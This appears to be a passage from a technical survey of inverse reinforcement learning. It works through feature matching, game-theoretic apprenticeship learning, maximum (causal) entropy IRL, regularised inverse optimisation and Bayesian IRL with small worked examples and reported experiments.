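Later methods no longer assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) models the reward as a smooth nonlinear function of the features. It represents the reward by its values at a limited number of points and fills in the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model for unknown functions. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as a short computer program, which people can read and correct.

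One of these programs, for a simulated hopping robot, shows how similar such a reward can be to Christiano's classifier. Its comments explain each bonus and penalty by whether a feature's value is typical of the expert's states or of the learner's. Because the program is readable, a person can check the code against the comments. One comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first two features, but the line below it lowers the reward for them.

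A more flexible form of reward is more likely to include the true reward, but it doesn't help identify it, because it also allows more ways to explain the same behaviour. In the three-room example, one feature per room already allowed every possible reward for the rooms, and the algorithm still returned the wrong weights.

### Matching the average but not the risk

Even with the right features and an unchanged environment, the guarantee covers only the expected return. Suppose the reward in room A is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the rewards in B and C are still 1 and 0, and the only feature is the reward itself. Both actions then have a feature expectation of 0.5. An expert might always take a1 because it must avoid C, but an agent that always takes a2 would still match the expert's feature expectation.

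A separate feature for each room would solve this case, but not the general problem. Consider a taxi driver who works two shifts. She earns 1 or 0 in the first with equal probability. In the second, she earns 1 if she works and 0 if she rests. She works the second shift only if she earned 0 in the first, so she always takes home 1. Suppose the state in the second shift doesn't include what she earned in the first. An agent that works the second shift at random half the time matches her in every state and earns 1 on average, but it takes home 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter of the time.

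Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, propose matching the whole distribution of returns. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 0.5 in the taxi example, and no policy that ignores the first shift's earnings can reduce it. They prove that the same gap can arise in a task with only three steps. Their policies therefore depend on both the current state and the reward collected so far, which is rounded to keep the number of cases manageable.

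One algorithm counts how often the expert took each action in each state at each running total of reward, and copies those frequencies. A second algorithm, which requires the transition probabilities, estimates the distribution of the expert's returns and uses a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest. The number of trajectories it needs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

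In simulations with 50 random MDPs and experts whose choices depended on the past, the counting algorithm reached an average distance of 0.005 after 10,000 trajectories, and the linear program reached 0.011. Two standard imitation methods, whose policies ignore the past, averaged 0.068, and more data hardly helped them. When the expert's choices depended only on the current state and time step, ordinary copying did slightly better than either new algorithm.

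Both algorithms need the expert's reward, which is unknown in IRL. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the transition probabilities are known, a moderate number of demonstrations is enough to match the expert's return distribution under every possible reward at once. But their proof assumes the learner can solve a very hard optimisation problem, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm can solve it even approximately.

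## Choosing among policies that match the expert

Several policies can often match an expert's feature expectations. Suppose a driver has three routes home, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and the only feature is the number of motorway miles. The driver averages 1.2 miles per trip. A learner can match this average by taking the 1-mile route 80% of the time and the 2-mile route 20% of the time, or by taking the 0-mile route 40% of the time and the 2-mile route 60% of the time. Many other mixtures also match. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever matching policy its search happens to reach.

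Matching also copies the expert's mistakes, as it did in the three-room example. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) therefore drops the requirement to match and looks for a policy that beats the expert. Maximum entropy methods keep the requirement and add a rule for choosing among the policies that match.

### A game over the unknown weights

Syed and Schapire assume that the true weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and that each feature lies between −1 and 1. The designer therefore has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad. A bad feature, such as collisions, enters with its sign reversed. The learner then solves

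v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E],

where π can be a mixture of policies. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player picks the policy, the other picks the weights, and each gains what the other loses.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the other player chooses the weights first. The learner can then respond with an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

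If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, v* is positive. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0.4, 0.4), and the available policies have (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5) and (0, 0). To match the expert, a learner has to follow the third policy, which collects neither feature, in about 27% of its runs. The game's solution mixes the first two equally and gets (0.55, 0.55), which beats the expert by 0.15 for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Always following the first policy would guarantee an advantage of only 0.1, because all the weight might be on the first feature.

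This advantage depends entirely on the signs. If the second feature is harmful and nothing else matters, the expert scores −0.4 and the learner scores −0.55. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure of a sign to include both the feature and its negative. But any gain on a feature is an equal loss on its negative, so doing this for every feature forces v* to 0, and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

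Even when the designer knows the correct signs of the rewards, the agent may do no better than the expert. In the three-room example, suppose again that the expert takes a1 80% of the time, and that the designer knows no room has a negative reward. An agent that takes a1 more often visits A more and B less, so it would do worse than the expert if only B had a reward. An agent that takes a1 less often would do worse if only A had one. The solution is therefore the expert's own 80/20 policy, although always taking a1 would be better.

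### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A linear program can solve small zero-sum games, but this one has a separate option for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire adapt a multiplicative-weights method by Freund and Schapire that never has to list them. With k features and T rounds, it works as follows:

1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their total and plan with the resulting reward.
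3. Compute the new policy's feature expectations μ, and multiply the weight of each feature i by β^Gᵢ, where Gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)).
4. Return to step 2 until T rounds are complete, then give each of the T policies probability 1/T.

Since β is below 1, a feature loses more weight the more the latest policy outperforms the expert on it. The next round therefore puts relatively more weight on the features where the learner's advantage is smallest. In the two-feature example, the first two policies tie under the initial weights. If planning returns (0.5, 0.6), the second feature loses more weight, so the next round returns (0.6, 0.5). The weights are then equal again, and the algorithm keeps alternating between the two policies, which produces the equal mixture.

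The most demanding computations in each round are solving one planning problem and calculating feature expectations once, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. But Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of rounds grows with log k instead of k log k. If planning and the other calculations are exact, 40.5 × ln k/(ε(1 − γ))² rounds are enough to come within ε of the guaranteed advantage.

This improvement doesn't appear when k is small. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 9,300 rounds, more than the 6,900 from the earlier analysis of the projection algorithm. With 1,000 features, it gives about 28,000 rounds, compared with about 1.15 million from the earlier analysis. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire later recast apprenticeship learning as a linear program, which removes the need to solve a planning problem in every round.

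The algorithm can also run without an expert if μ_E is set to zero, in which case it finds the policy with the best return under the worst possible weights. In the three-room example with nonnegative rewards, this policy takes a1 a third of the time, so the agent is equally likely to end up in each room. The policy's true return is about 0.53, compared with 0.58 for the 80/20 expert, so the demonstrations help here even though the expert makes mistakes.

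### Better by whose standards?

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and going fast. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly, tried to hit cars and went off the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
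|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game algorithm without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm drove less safely after watching the fast expert than it did with no expert. This follows from the guarantee that the learner will score no worse than the expert. The true reward might depend only on speed, so slowing down would risk a lower score than the expert's.

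Syed and Schapire call the policies learned from both experts significantly better than the experts' own. They are better by the standards the designer built into the signs. Fewer collisions are no improvement by the fast expert's standards, and the learned policy is a failure by the bad expert's. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, by contrast, the learner was supposed to reproduce the nasty driver's collisions. An algorithm that improves on the expert needs information about what counts as an improvement, which the designer supplies here.

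For some tasks this information is easy to supply. *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* applies a similar method to a model that learns from one correct answer per question, as in supervised fine-tuning. It assumes that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a known set of candidates, but doesn't restrict how the demonstrator picks among correct answers. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, which is closer to copying, can fail in the same setting.

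### The least committed match

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) keeps the requirement to match the expert's feature averages and chooses the probability distribution over paths that meets it with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P(path) log P(path), which is larger when the probability is more evenly spread. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths over others for reasons that the feature averages don't support.

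The form of the solution follows from a short calculation. Let f be the list of feature totals along a path and f̃ the expert's average totals. The learner maximises the entropy subject to Σ P(path) f = f̃ and Σ P(path) = 1. Attaching a multiplier θᵢ to each feature constraint and a multiplier ν to the last one gives

−Σ P log P + θ·(Σ P f − f̃) + ν(Σ P − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero gives −log P(path) − 1 + θ·f + ν = 0, and therefore

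P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

To find θ, the learner maximises the average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f under the model, so

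gradient of L = expert's features − model's features.

The learner raises the weight on any feature whose total is higher for the expert than the model predicts, and stops when the two totals match. With deterministic transitions, L has no local maxima other than the global one. For the driver who averages 1.2 motorway miles, θ ≈ 0.30, which gives probabilities of about 24%, 32% and 44% for the routes with 0, 1 and 2 miles.

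Listing every path would be impossible in a large MDP, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's features in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the end of the task and adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths that begin with each action in each state. Dividing an action's total by its state's total gives the action's probability. The second pass uses these probabilities to work forward from the start and find how often the agent visits each state.

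Because the features match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. In an extended abstract also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey emphasise that the learner earns nearly the expert's return even when it can't recover the expert's exact reward from the data.

### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles, and divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, noisy or full of loops, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The MDP's states were more than 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted turns of different kinds and miles of road by type, speed and number of lanes.

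Each model received a trip's start and destination and had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann expert, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Boltzmann expert, best route under the learned reward | 77.74% | 50.75% |
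| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvements are statistically significant but small. The test includes some transfer, since each destination defines a slightly different MDP and the learner uses one set of weights for all of them, but the roads and drivers stay the same. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the figures measure prediction rather than regret.

The maximum entropy and Boltzmann models count alternatives differently. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places. One is separate from the start, while the other two share their first stretch and then fork. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A Boltzmann expert is equally likely to take either first turn, and either branch at the fork, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. The Boltzmann probabilities can change on the return trip because the junctions come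 in a different order.

Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw of the Boltzmann model, which can make the best policy less likely than a worse one. But counting whole paths also has an odd effect, since it raises the driver's chance of heading toward the fork from 1/2 to 2/3 even if the fork is only a choice between two sides of the same small square.

### Random outcomes

With random transitions, a path depends on luck as well as on the agent's choices. Ziebart and colleagues handled this in 2008 by multiplying exp(θ·f) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. They described this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In the three-room example with the true rewards, the approximation gives these relative weights:

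- exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82 for the path to A
- ½ × exp(1) ≈ 1.36 for the path to B
- ½ × exp(0) = 0.5 for the path to C

Action a2 gets the sum of the last two, 1.86, so the model predicts a2 slightly more often than a1 even though a2 is worse on average. Because the formula treats the random outcome as partly the agent's choice, it also implies that an agent taking a2 reaches B 73% of the time, when the real chance is 50%.

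*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a more extreme example. An agent can take a safe two-step path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that ends half the time in a state with a reward of −100. If the discount factor is small enough, the approximation predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. A learner using the approximation would therefore have to infer a distorted reward to explain why people avoid such a shortcut.

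Using the plain entropy of the trajectories doesn't solve the problem. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of the uncertainty in the agent's actions and the uncertainty in the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. In the three-room example with no features to match, the plain entropy is highest when all three rooms are equally likely, which requires taking a2 two-thirds of the time.

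Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, count only the first part. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given what the agent knows when it acts, and excludes any information from later states. With no features to match, it gives a1 and a2 equal probability. With features, the solution is

Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + γE[V(y)],
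V(x) = log Σₐ exp Q(x, a),
π(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a) − V(x)),

where R(x, a) is the reward θ·φ(x, a). This is ordinary planning with a "soft" maximum in place of the usual one. The average over next states is now outside the exponential, so luck no longer counts as a choice. For the true rewards in the three-room example, the model takes a1 with probability exp(0.6)/(exp(0.6) + exp(0.5)), or about 52%. The learner updates θ just as before, by the difference between the expert's features and the model's, and if transitions are deterministic the two methods are the same.

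Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also give a reason for this choice that doesn't depend on how people behave. Suppose a forecaster must predict the expert's actions knowing only the expert's average features. The penalty for each action is −log P, where P is the probability the forecaster gave that action. The maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case average penalty. Like Syed and Schapire's policy, it solves a game against an unknown opponent, but it protects against bad predictions instead of bad returns.

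### A unique policy without a unique reward

If the expert in the three-room example takes a1 80% of the time, the model must do the same. The ratio of the two action probabilities is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the formula for π makes this equal to exp(Q(s, a1) − Q(s, a2)). Hence

A − ½(B + C) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The agent's options inside the rooms are the same everywhere, so they cancel. The true gap is 0.1, but the difference in scale is harmless.

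This one equation has three unknown rewards, so it can't determine them all. It holds for (1.39, 0, 0), and also for (8.32, 13.86, 0), which is the true reward multiplied by about 13.9. If a2 changes so that it always leads to B, a1 is better under the first reward and a2 is better under the second. The principle of maximum entropy has picked one policy, as intended, but it doesn't determine which reward to use in a new environment.

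The algorithm still returns a particular reward, which depends on its starting weights. Every gradient step is a multiple of (1, −½, −½), because the expert's features and the model's can differ only through how often each policy takes a1. Starting from zero weights, the learner ends at about (0.92, −0.46, −0.46). Room B again gets a negative reward, and the agent loses 0.4 when a2 changes to always lead to B.

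In the original environment, planning with the learned reward can improve on the expert. An optimal planner always takes a1 and gets 0.6, while the expert and the matching policy both get 0.58. In effect, the planner treats the expert's rarer action as a mistake. If the expert had taken a2 80% of the time, the planner would always take a2 and get 0.5, less than that expert's 0.52.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey found an improvement of this kind in a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect demonstrations by adding noise to a controller that was optimal for hovering. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the observed behaviour optimal. The controller planned from the cost learned by maximum causal entropy was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. They prove that it can't be worse when the true cost is quadratic, as it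 was here but isn't in the three-room example.

Gleave and Toyer call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL and describe versions for problems too large for a table. One version, Adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's and derives the reward from it, much as in Christiano's account of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If training succeeds fully, the reward for each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. For the 80/20 expert, this is −0.22 for a1 and −1.61 for a2. This reward reproduces the expert's policy but contains no information about the rooms, so an agent that plans with it keeps favouring a1 after a2 changes.

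Good performance can hide this sort of failure. Gleave and Toyer cite a simulated hopping robot whose trial ends when it falls. A constant positive reward for each step until the trial ends is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. A learned reward that does well on this task may therefore have captured little beyond the rule for ending a trial.

### Starting from a guess at the reward

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, deal with the choice of reward directly. Inverse optimisation infers the objective of an optimisation problem from an observed solution. Their version starts from a guess R̂ at the reward and allows for a suboptimal expert. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards the learner minimises

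α‖R − R̂‖² + [J_R(best policy) − J_R(expert)],

where J_R is the expected return under R. (This α is unrelated to the Boltzmann expert's.) The second term measures how suboptimal the expert would be if R were the true reward. The first is a regulariser, a penalty that here keeps R close to the guess. Junca and Leiva show that with α = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning, which can settle on any reward that makes the second term zero. As α grows, the guess matters more.

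In the rooms example, the second term is smallest for the 80/20 expert when a1 and a2 tie, because an expert that uses both actions is optimal only if they tie. If the guess is exactly right, (0.6, 1, 0), then α = 1 gives a learned reward of about (0.53, 1.03, 0.03) and a policy that takes a1 93% of the time, compared with the expert's 80%. With α = 1.5 or more, the policy always takes a1, so the guess has corrected the expert's mistakes. An agent using the learned reward also goes to B once a2 leads there for certain.

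A guess of (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) produces the same policies in the original environment, but with α = 1 the learned reward is degenerate, at about 0.53 in every room. The demonstrations can only shift the guess by multiples of (1, −½, −½), so they never change the designer's guessed difference between B and C. A guess can also make the policy worse. With α = 1 and a guess of (0.4, 1, 0), which wrongly favours a2, the agent takes a1 only 67% of the time and earns less than the expert.

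Junca and Leiva insist that the guess come from information other than the demonstrations, such as market prices or physical constraints. A guess inferred from the expert's behaviour would already explain that behaviour, so it couldn't correct the expert's errors.

The main test concerns a shop that decides how much stock to order. Each unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15. The optimal policy restocks to 14 units. The simulated expert acts as if each unit cost 5 to order and 8 to hold, so it keeps too little stock. With a guess of 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for sales, and α = 0.1, the learned policy matches the optimal one except in the five states with the most stock, where it orders one or two units. The recovered figures are 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The ordering cost is closer to the true value than the guess was, but the holding cost is slightly further away.

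In another test with this expert, Junca and Leiva used the true costs as the guess. The learned costs approached the true ones as α rose, and the policy outperformed the expert throughout. This confirms that the regulariser works as designed, but a learner given the true costs could have planned perfectly without the expert. When they used an optimal expert instead and added errors of up to 100% to the guess, the learned costs moved further from the true ones as the errors grew.

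A gridworld experiment tested partial knowledge more realistically, with a suboptimal expert and a guess that marked only half of the obstacles and half of the goals. With a moderate α, the learned costs showed the main obstacles more accurately than with no guess (α = 0), and the policy changed little. This improvement could matter if the environment changed, although the experiment didn't test that. When α was too large, the learned costs left out obstacles that were missing from the guess and rare in the demonstrations. Junca and Leiva give no rule for choosing α. A sensible value depends on how far the designer trusts the guess compared with the expert, which can't be determined from the demonstrations alone.

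## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps a distribution over rewards

Junca and Leiva's learner starts from one guess at the reward and ends with one reward, with no measure of confidence in either. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaces both with probability distributions. The prior gives the probability of each possible reward before the learner sees the demonstrations, and the posterior gives it afterwards.

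They argue that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward. In their example, an expert moves among four states and keeps returning to state 1. From there its usual action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain this behaviour.

Unlike Lazzati's feasible set, which also contains many candidate rewards, a posterior can rank them and can include rewards under which the expert sometimes makes mistakes. The feasible set excludes a reward if the expert makes even one mistake under it.

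### From demonstrations to a posterior

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a reward R after observations O is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of O if R is the true reward:

P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) × P(R).

To get a likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its reward, and isn't exploring at random, for example. They also assume that its policy stays the same over time. The observations are then independent once R is given, so their likelihoods multiply. For an expert that takes action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the likelihood is

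P(sᵢ, aᵢ | R) = exp(αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Zᵢ,

where Q* is the action value under an optimal policy for R, α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This model needs much less from the expert than Ng and Russell's condition does. The expert may contradict itself, and the learner doesn't have to see a complete policy or even whole trajectories. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that isolated pairs of states and actions are enough. The learner can also combine records from several experts by multiplying their likelihoods, as long as the experts share a reward.

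### The normaliser depends on the reward

The expert's action probabilities in a state add up to 1 only if Zᵢ is the sum of exp(αQ*(sᵢ, b, R)) over all actions b. This sum changes with R, but Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant, absorbing it into the overall constant of the posterior and dropping it in their proof about sampling.

The three-room example shows what goes wrong. Their action values include the reward of the current state, so Q*(s, a1) = R(s) + A and Q*(s, a2) = R(s) + ½(B + C). If Z is constant, each time the expert takes a1 the probability of a reward is multiplied by

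exp(α(R(s) + A)).

B and C don't appear, so the learner's distribution over them is the same after a thousand demonstrations as it was before the first. Its estimate of R(s) rises, even though R(s) doesn't affect any choice. If the expert takes a2, the factor is exp(α(R(s) + ½(B + C))), which raises the estimates of B and C without comparing them to A.

Raising a state's reward never lowers an action value, so every observation raises some reward estimates and lowers none. With a uniform prior, giving every state the highest allowed reward is therefore always a most probable answer, even though this reward is constant and thus degenerate.

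Dividing by the correct sum fixes this and gives the "softmax" form of the likelihood. In the three-room example, exp(αR(s)) is then a factor of every term, so it cancels. This leaves the earlier formula for a Boltzmann expert, which depends only on the gap A − ½(B + C).

Most later papers, including *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), use the softmax form and credit it to the 2007 paper. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) repeats the original formula with its constant. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the softmax form, and also uses the posterior to plan for risk-averse criteria. The calculations below use the softmax form too.

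### Two rewards that stay tied

Suppose the learner in the three-room example considers only three rewards, (0.6, 1, 0), (0.6, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and gives each a prior probability of 1/3. It assumes a Boltzmann expert with α = 5. It then watches the expert take a1 in 62 of 100 trials and a2 in the other 38. If the expert would take a1 with probability p under a given reward, that reward's likelihood is p⁶² × (1 − p)³⁸.

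| Reward (A, B, C) | Gap between a1 and a2 | Predicted chance of a1 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 62.2% | ½ |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 62.2% | ½ |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 99.3% | about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

Each a1 favors the reward (1, 0, 0) over the other two by a factor of 1.6. But an expert with that reward would almost never take a2, so each a2 counts against it by a factor of 56. After 38 a2s, its probability is effectively zero.

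The other two rewards predict the same behaviour, so every further choice multiplies their probabilities by the same number. They stay at ½ each however long the learner watches, so the Bayesian method records the ambiguity without removing it.

The mean of the posterior is

½ × (0.6, 1, 0) + ½ × (0.6, 0, 1) = (0.6, 0.5, 0.5).

This is the learned reward from the first section. It works in the original environment, but once a2 leads to B for certain, an agent using it still goes to room A and earns 0.4 less than it could under the true reward.

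The agent with a posterior also chooses a1, but it can calculate the risk in that choice. Switching to a2 would gain 0.4 or lose 0.6 with equal probability, so a1 has the higher expected reward. The agent can also calculate the value of learning which reward is true before it chooses. It would then collect 1 or 0.6 with equal probability, an average of 0.8 instead of 0.6. It therefore has reason to give up as much as 0.2 in reward to find out, for example by asking the expert.

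The choice also depends on which candidates the designer listed. If (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) replaces (0.6, 0, 1), the gap is still 0.1, and the same 100 trials again leave two rewards with probability ½ each. But the mean is now (0.6, 0.75, 0.25), so the agent goes to B in the changed environment. The demonstrations provide no information about the difference between B and C, so the agent's estimate of it comes only from the prior.

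The posterior is also only as accurate as the learner's model of the expert. After 20 choices by the perfect expert described earlier, this learner would assign more than 99.9% probability to (1, 0, 0).

### What the priors assume

A realistic learner has a prior over all possible rewards instead of a list of three. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several such priors. In four of them, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. They justify this assumption by the principle of maximum entropy when nothing else is known.

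Suppose the learner has watched the three-room expert long enough to know that the gap is 0.1. The table gives the rewards that each prior then favours most. Rewards are bounded between −1 and 1 under the uniform prior, and between 0 and 1 under the Beta prior.

| Prior | What it assumes | Most favoured (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing except the bounds | Any reward with this gap, all equally |
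| Gaussian | Most rewards are near zero, and large ones are very rare | About (0.07, −0.03, −0.03) |
| Laplacian | Most rewards are very close to zero, but a few may be large | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| Beta | Rewards lie near one end of the range or the other | (0.6, 1, 0), (0.6, 0, 1), (0.1, 0, 0) and others with two values at 0 or 1 |

The Gaussian prior spreads the gap over all three rooms because it penalises the square of each reward, so several small rewards are penalised less than one larger one. The Laplacian prior penalises the absolute value, so it puts the whole gap on room A, where each unit of reward widens the gap most. Both priors favour rewards near zero, which is as awkward here as it was in Ng and Russell's penalty.

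The true reward is among the most probable only under the Beta prior, and this is partly luck, because the example's rewards happen to be exactly 1 and 0. Ramachandran and Amir recommend this prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones. But the density they print is symmetric, so on average it gives half the states rewards in the upper half of the range. A designer who expects few goals would need a skewed version.

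"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests an "improper" prior for designers who don't want to set bounds on the rewards. This prior gives every reward the same density, however large the reward is. It never works with the softmax likelihood, because adding the same number to all rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged. The posterior density therefore stays the same however far the rewards are shifted, so its integral is infinite and it has no mean.

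The four independent priors and the likelihood are all symmetric in B and C, so the posterior mean always gives the two rooms the same reward. An agent that uses this mean will value a sure route to B exactly as it valued the gamble between B and C. If it preferred a1 before the change, it will prefer a1 afterwards.

The Ising prior, named after a model of magnetism, drops the assumption of independence. It assigns density proportional to

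exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. J controls how strongly neighbours' rewards are related, and H pushes all rewards up or down. Ramachandran and Amir want neighbours to have similar rewards. With the signs as printed, this requires a negative J, since a positive one would favour neighbours with opposite rewards.

### Is Ng and Russell's program a special case?

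Ramachandran and Amir state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, under a Laplacian prior. The claim assumes that the expert is optimal and that the learner knows the expert's whole policy.

The claim is partly right, because the logarithm of a Laplacian prior is, up to a constant, a negative multiple of ‖R‖₁, the penalty in Ng and Russell's objective. But the objective, as Zhu and colleagues write it, also adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the next-best one, and it imposes optimality as a hard constraint. Neither the sum nor the constraint comes from the prior, so both would have to come from the likelihood.

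With the likelihood as printed, they don't. Suppose the learner sees one action in each state of the three-room example. The values of the observed actions add up to

R(s) + 3A + 2B + 2C.

If the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the prior is weak, the most probable reward is 1 everywhere, which makes a1 and a2 tie. Ng and Russell designed their program to avoid such ties, and it returns (1, −1, −1) when its penalty is weak.

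The softmax form comes closer because it depends on the gaps. But each extra unit of gap raises the likelihood by less as the gap grows, while it always adds the same amount to the linear program's objective. With α = 5 and a penalty of 1 per unit of reward, the most probable reward is about (0.28, 0, 0). The linear program sets A either to its bound or to zero, except at the single value of λ where everything in between scores equally well. The softmax form also allows violations of optimality. A very large α makes them improbable, but it also makes the likelihood nearly the same for every reward that satisfies the condition strictly, so the preference for wide gaps disappears.

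Choi and Kim show that Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories can also be written as a search for the most probable reward, but with a different prior and likelihood. The prior is uniform instead of Laplacian, and the likelihood is proportional to exp(β × [expert's estimated value − optimal value]), where β is a scale factor. They fit several other methods into the same framework, including maximum margin planning, Syed and Schapire's game and maximum entropy IRL. This helps compare the methods' assumptions, but it doesn't show that the methods share a model of the expert, because taking the exponential of almost any objective turns it into a "likelihood".

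So the 2007 claim holds for the penalty, and not for the program as a whole.

### Why plan with the mean reward

A learner that needs a single reward has to pick one from the posterior, and the best pick depends on how it measures error. Suppose it measures the squared error in each state. For an estimate r of a state's reward R, the expected error is

E[(R − r)²] = Var(R) + (E[R] − r)²,

where Var(R), the variance, doesn't depend on r. The second term is zero when r is the mean, so the mean is the best estimate. (If the learner measures the absolute error instead, the best estimate is the median.) For the two tied rewards above, the mean has an expected squared error of 0.5, and betting on either candidate has an expected error of 1.

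A learner that wants to act well has a different aim. Ramachandran and Amir define the policy loss of π as

‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖ₚ,

where V*(R) lists the optimal value of every state, and V^π(R) lists the values under π. The p-norm ‖x‖ₚ is (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), so p = 1 gives the sum of the shortfalls and p = 2 gives the ordinary length of the list. Their theorem says that for every p, the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises the expected loss.

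In the matrix formula behind Ng and Russell's condition, the value of a fixed policy π is linear in the rewards. Its expected value over the posterior therefore equals its value under the posterior mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value in every state.

The theorem follows for p = 1. No policy beats the optimal one, so the shortfalls are never negative, and the loss is the sum of V*(R) over states minus the sum of V^π(R). The first sum doesn't depend on π, and the optimal policy for the mean reward maximises the expectation of the second, so it minimises the expected loss. The same reasoning applies to any weighted sum over states, including the expected return from the start state.

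For other values of p, the printed proof skips a step. The norm is no longer linear, so the highest expected value in every state doesn't imply the lowest expected norm. In fact, the theorem can fail. Suppose there are two places the agent might start. From one of them it can enter room D or E, and from the other it can enter room F or G. With γ = 0.5, each room is again worth its own reward. Two rewards are equally likely:

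| | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Other candidate | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

An agent that plans with the mean goes to D and F. Whichever candidate is true, it loses 1 at one of the two starting points and nothing at the other, so its loss is 1 for every p. An agent that goes to D and G loses 1 at one starting point and 1.1 at the other if the upper candidate is true, and nothing if the other candidate is true. For p = 1, its expected loss is ½ × 2.1 = 1.05, slightly worse than planning with the mean. For p = 2, it is ½ × √(1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.74, clearly better.

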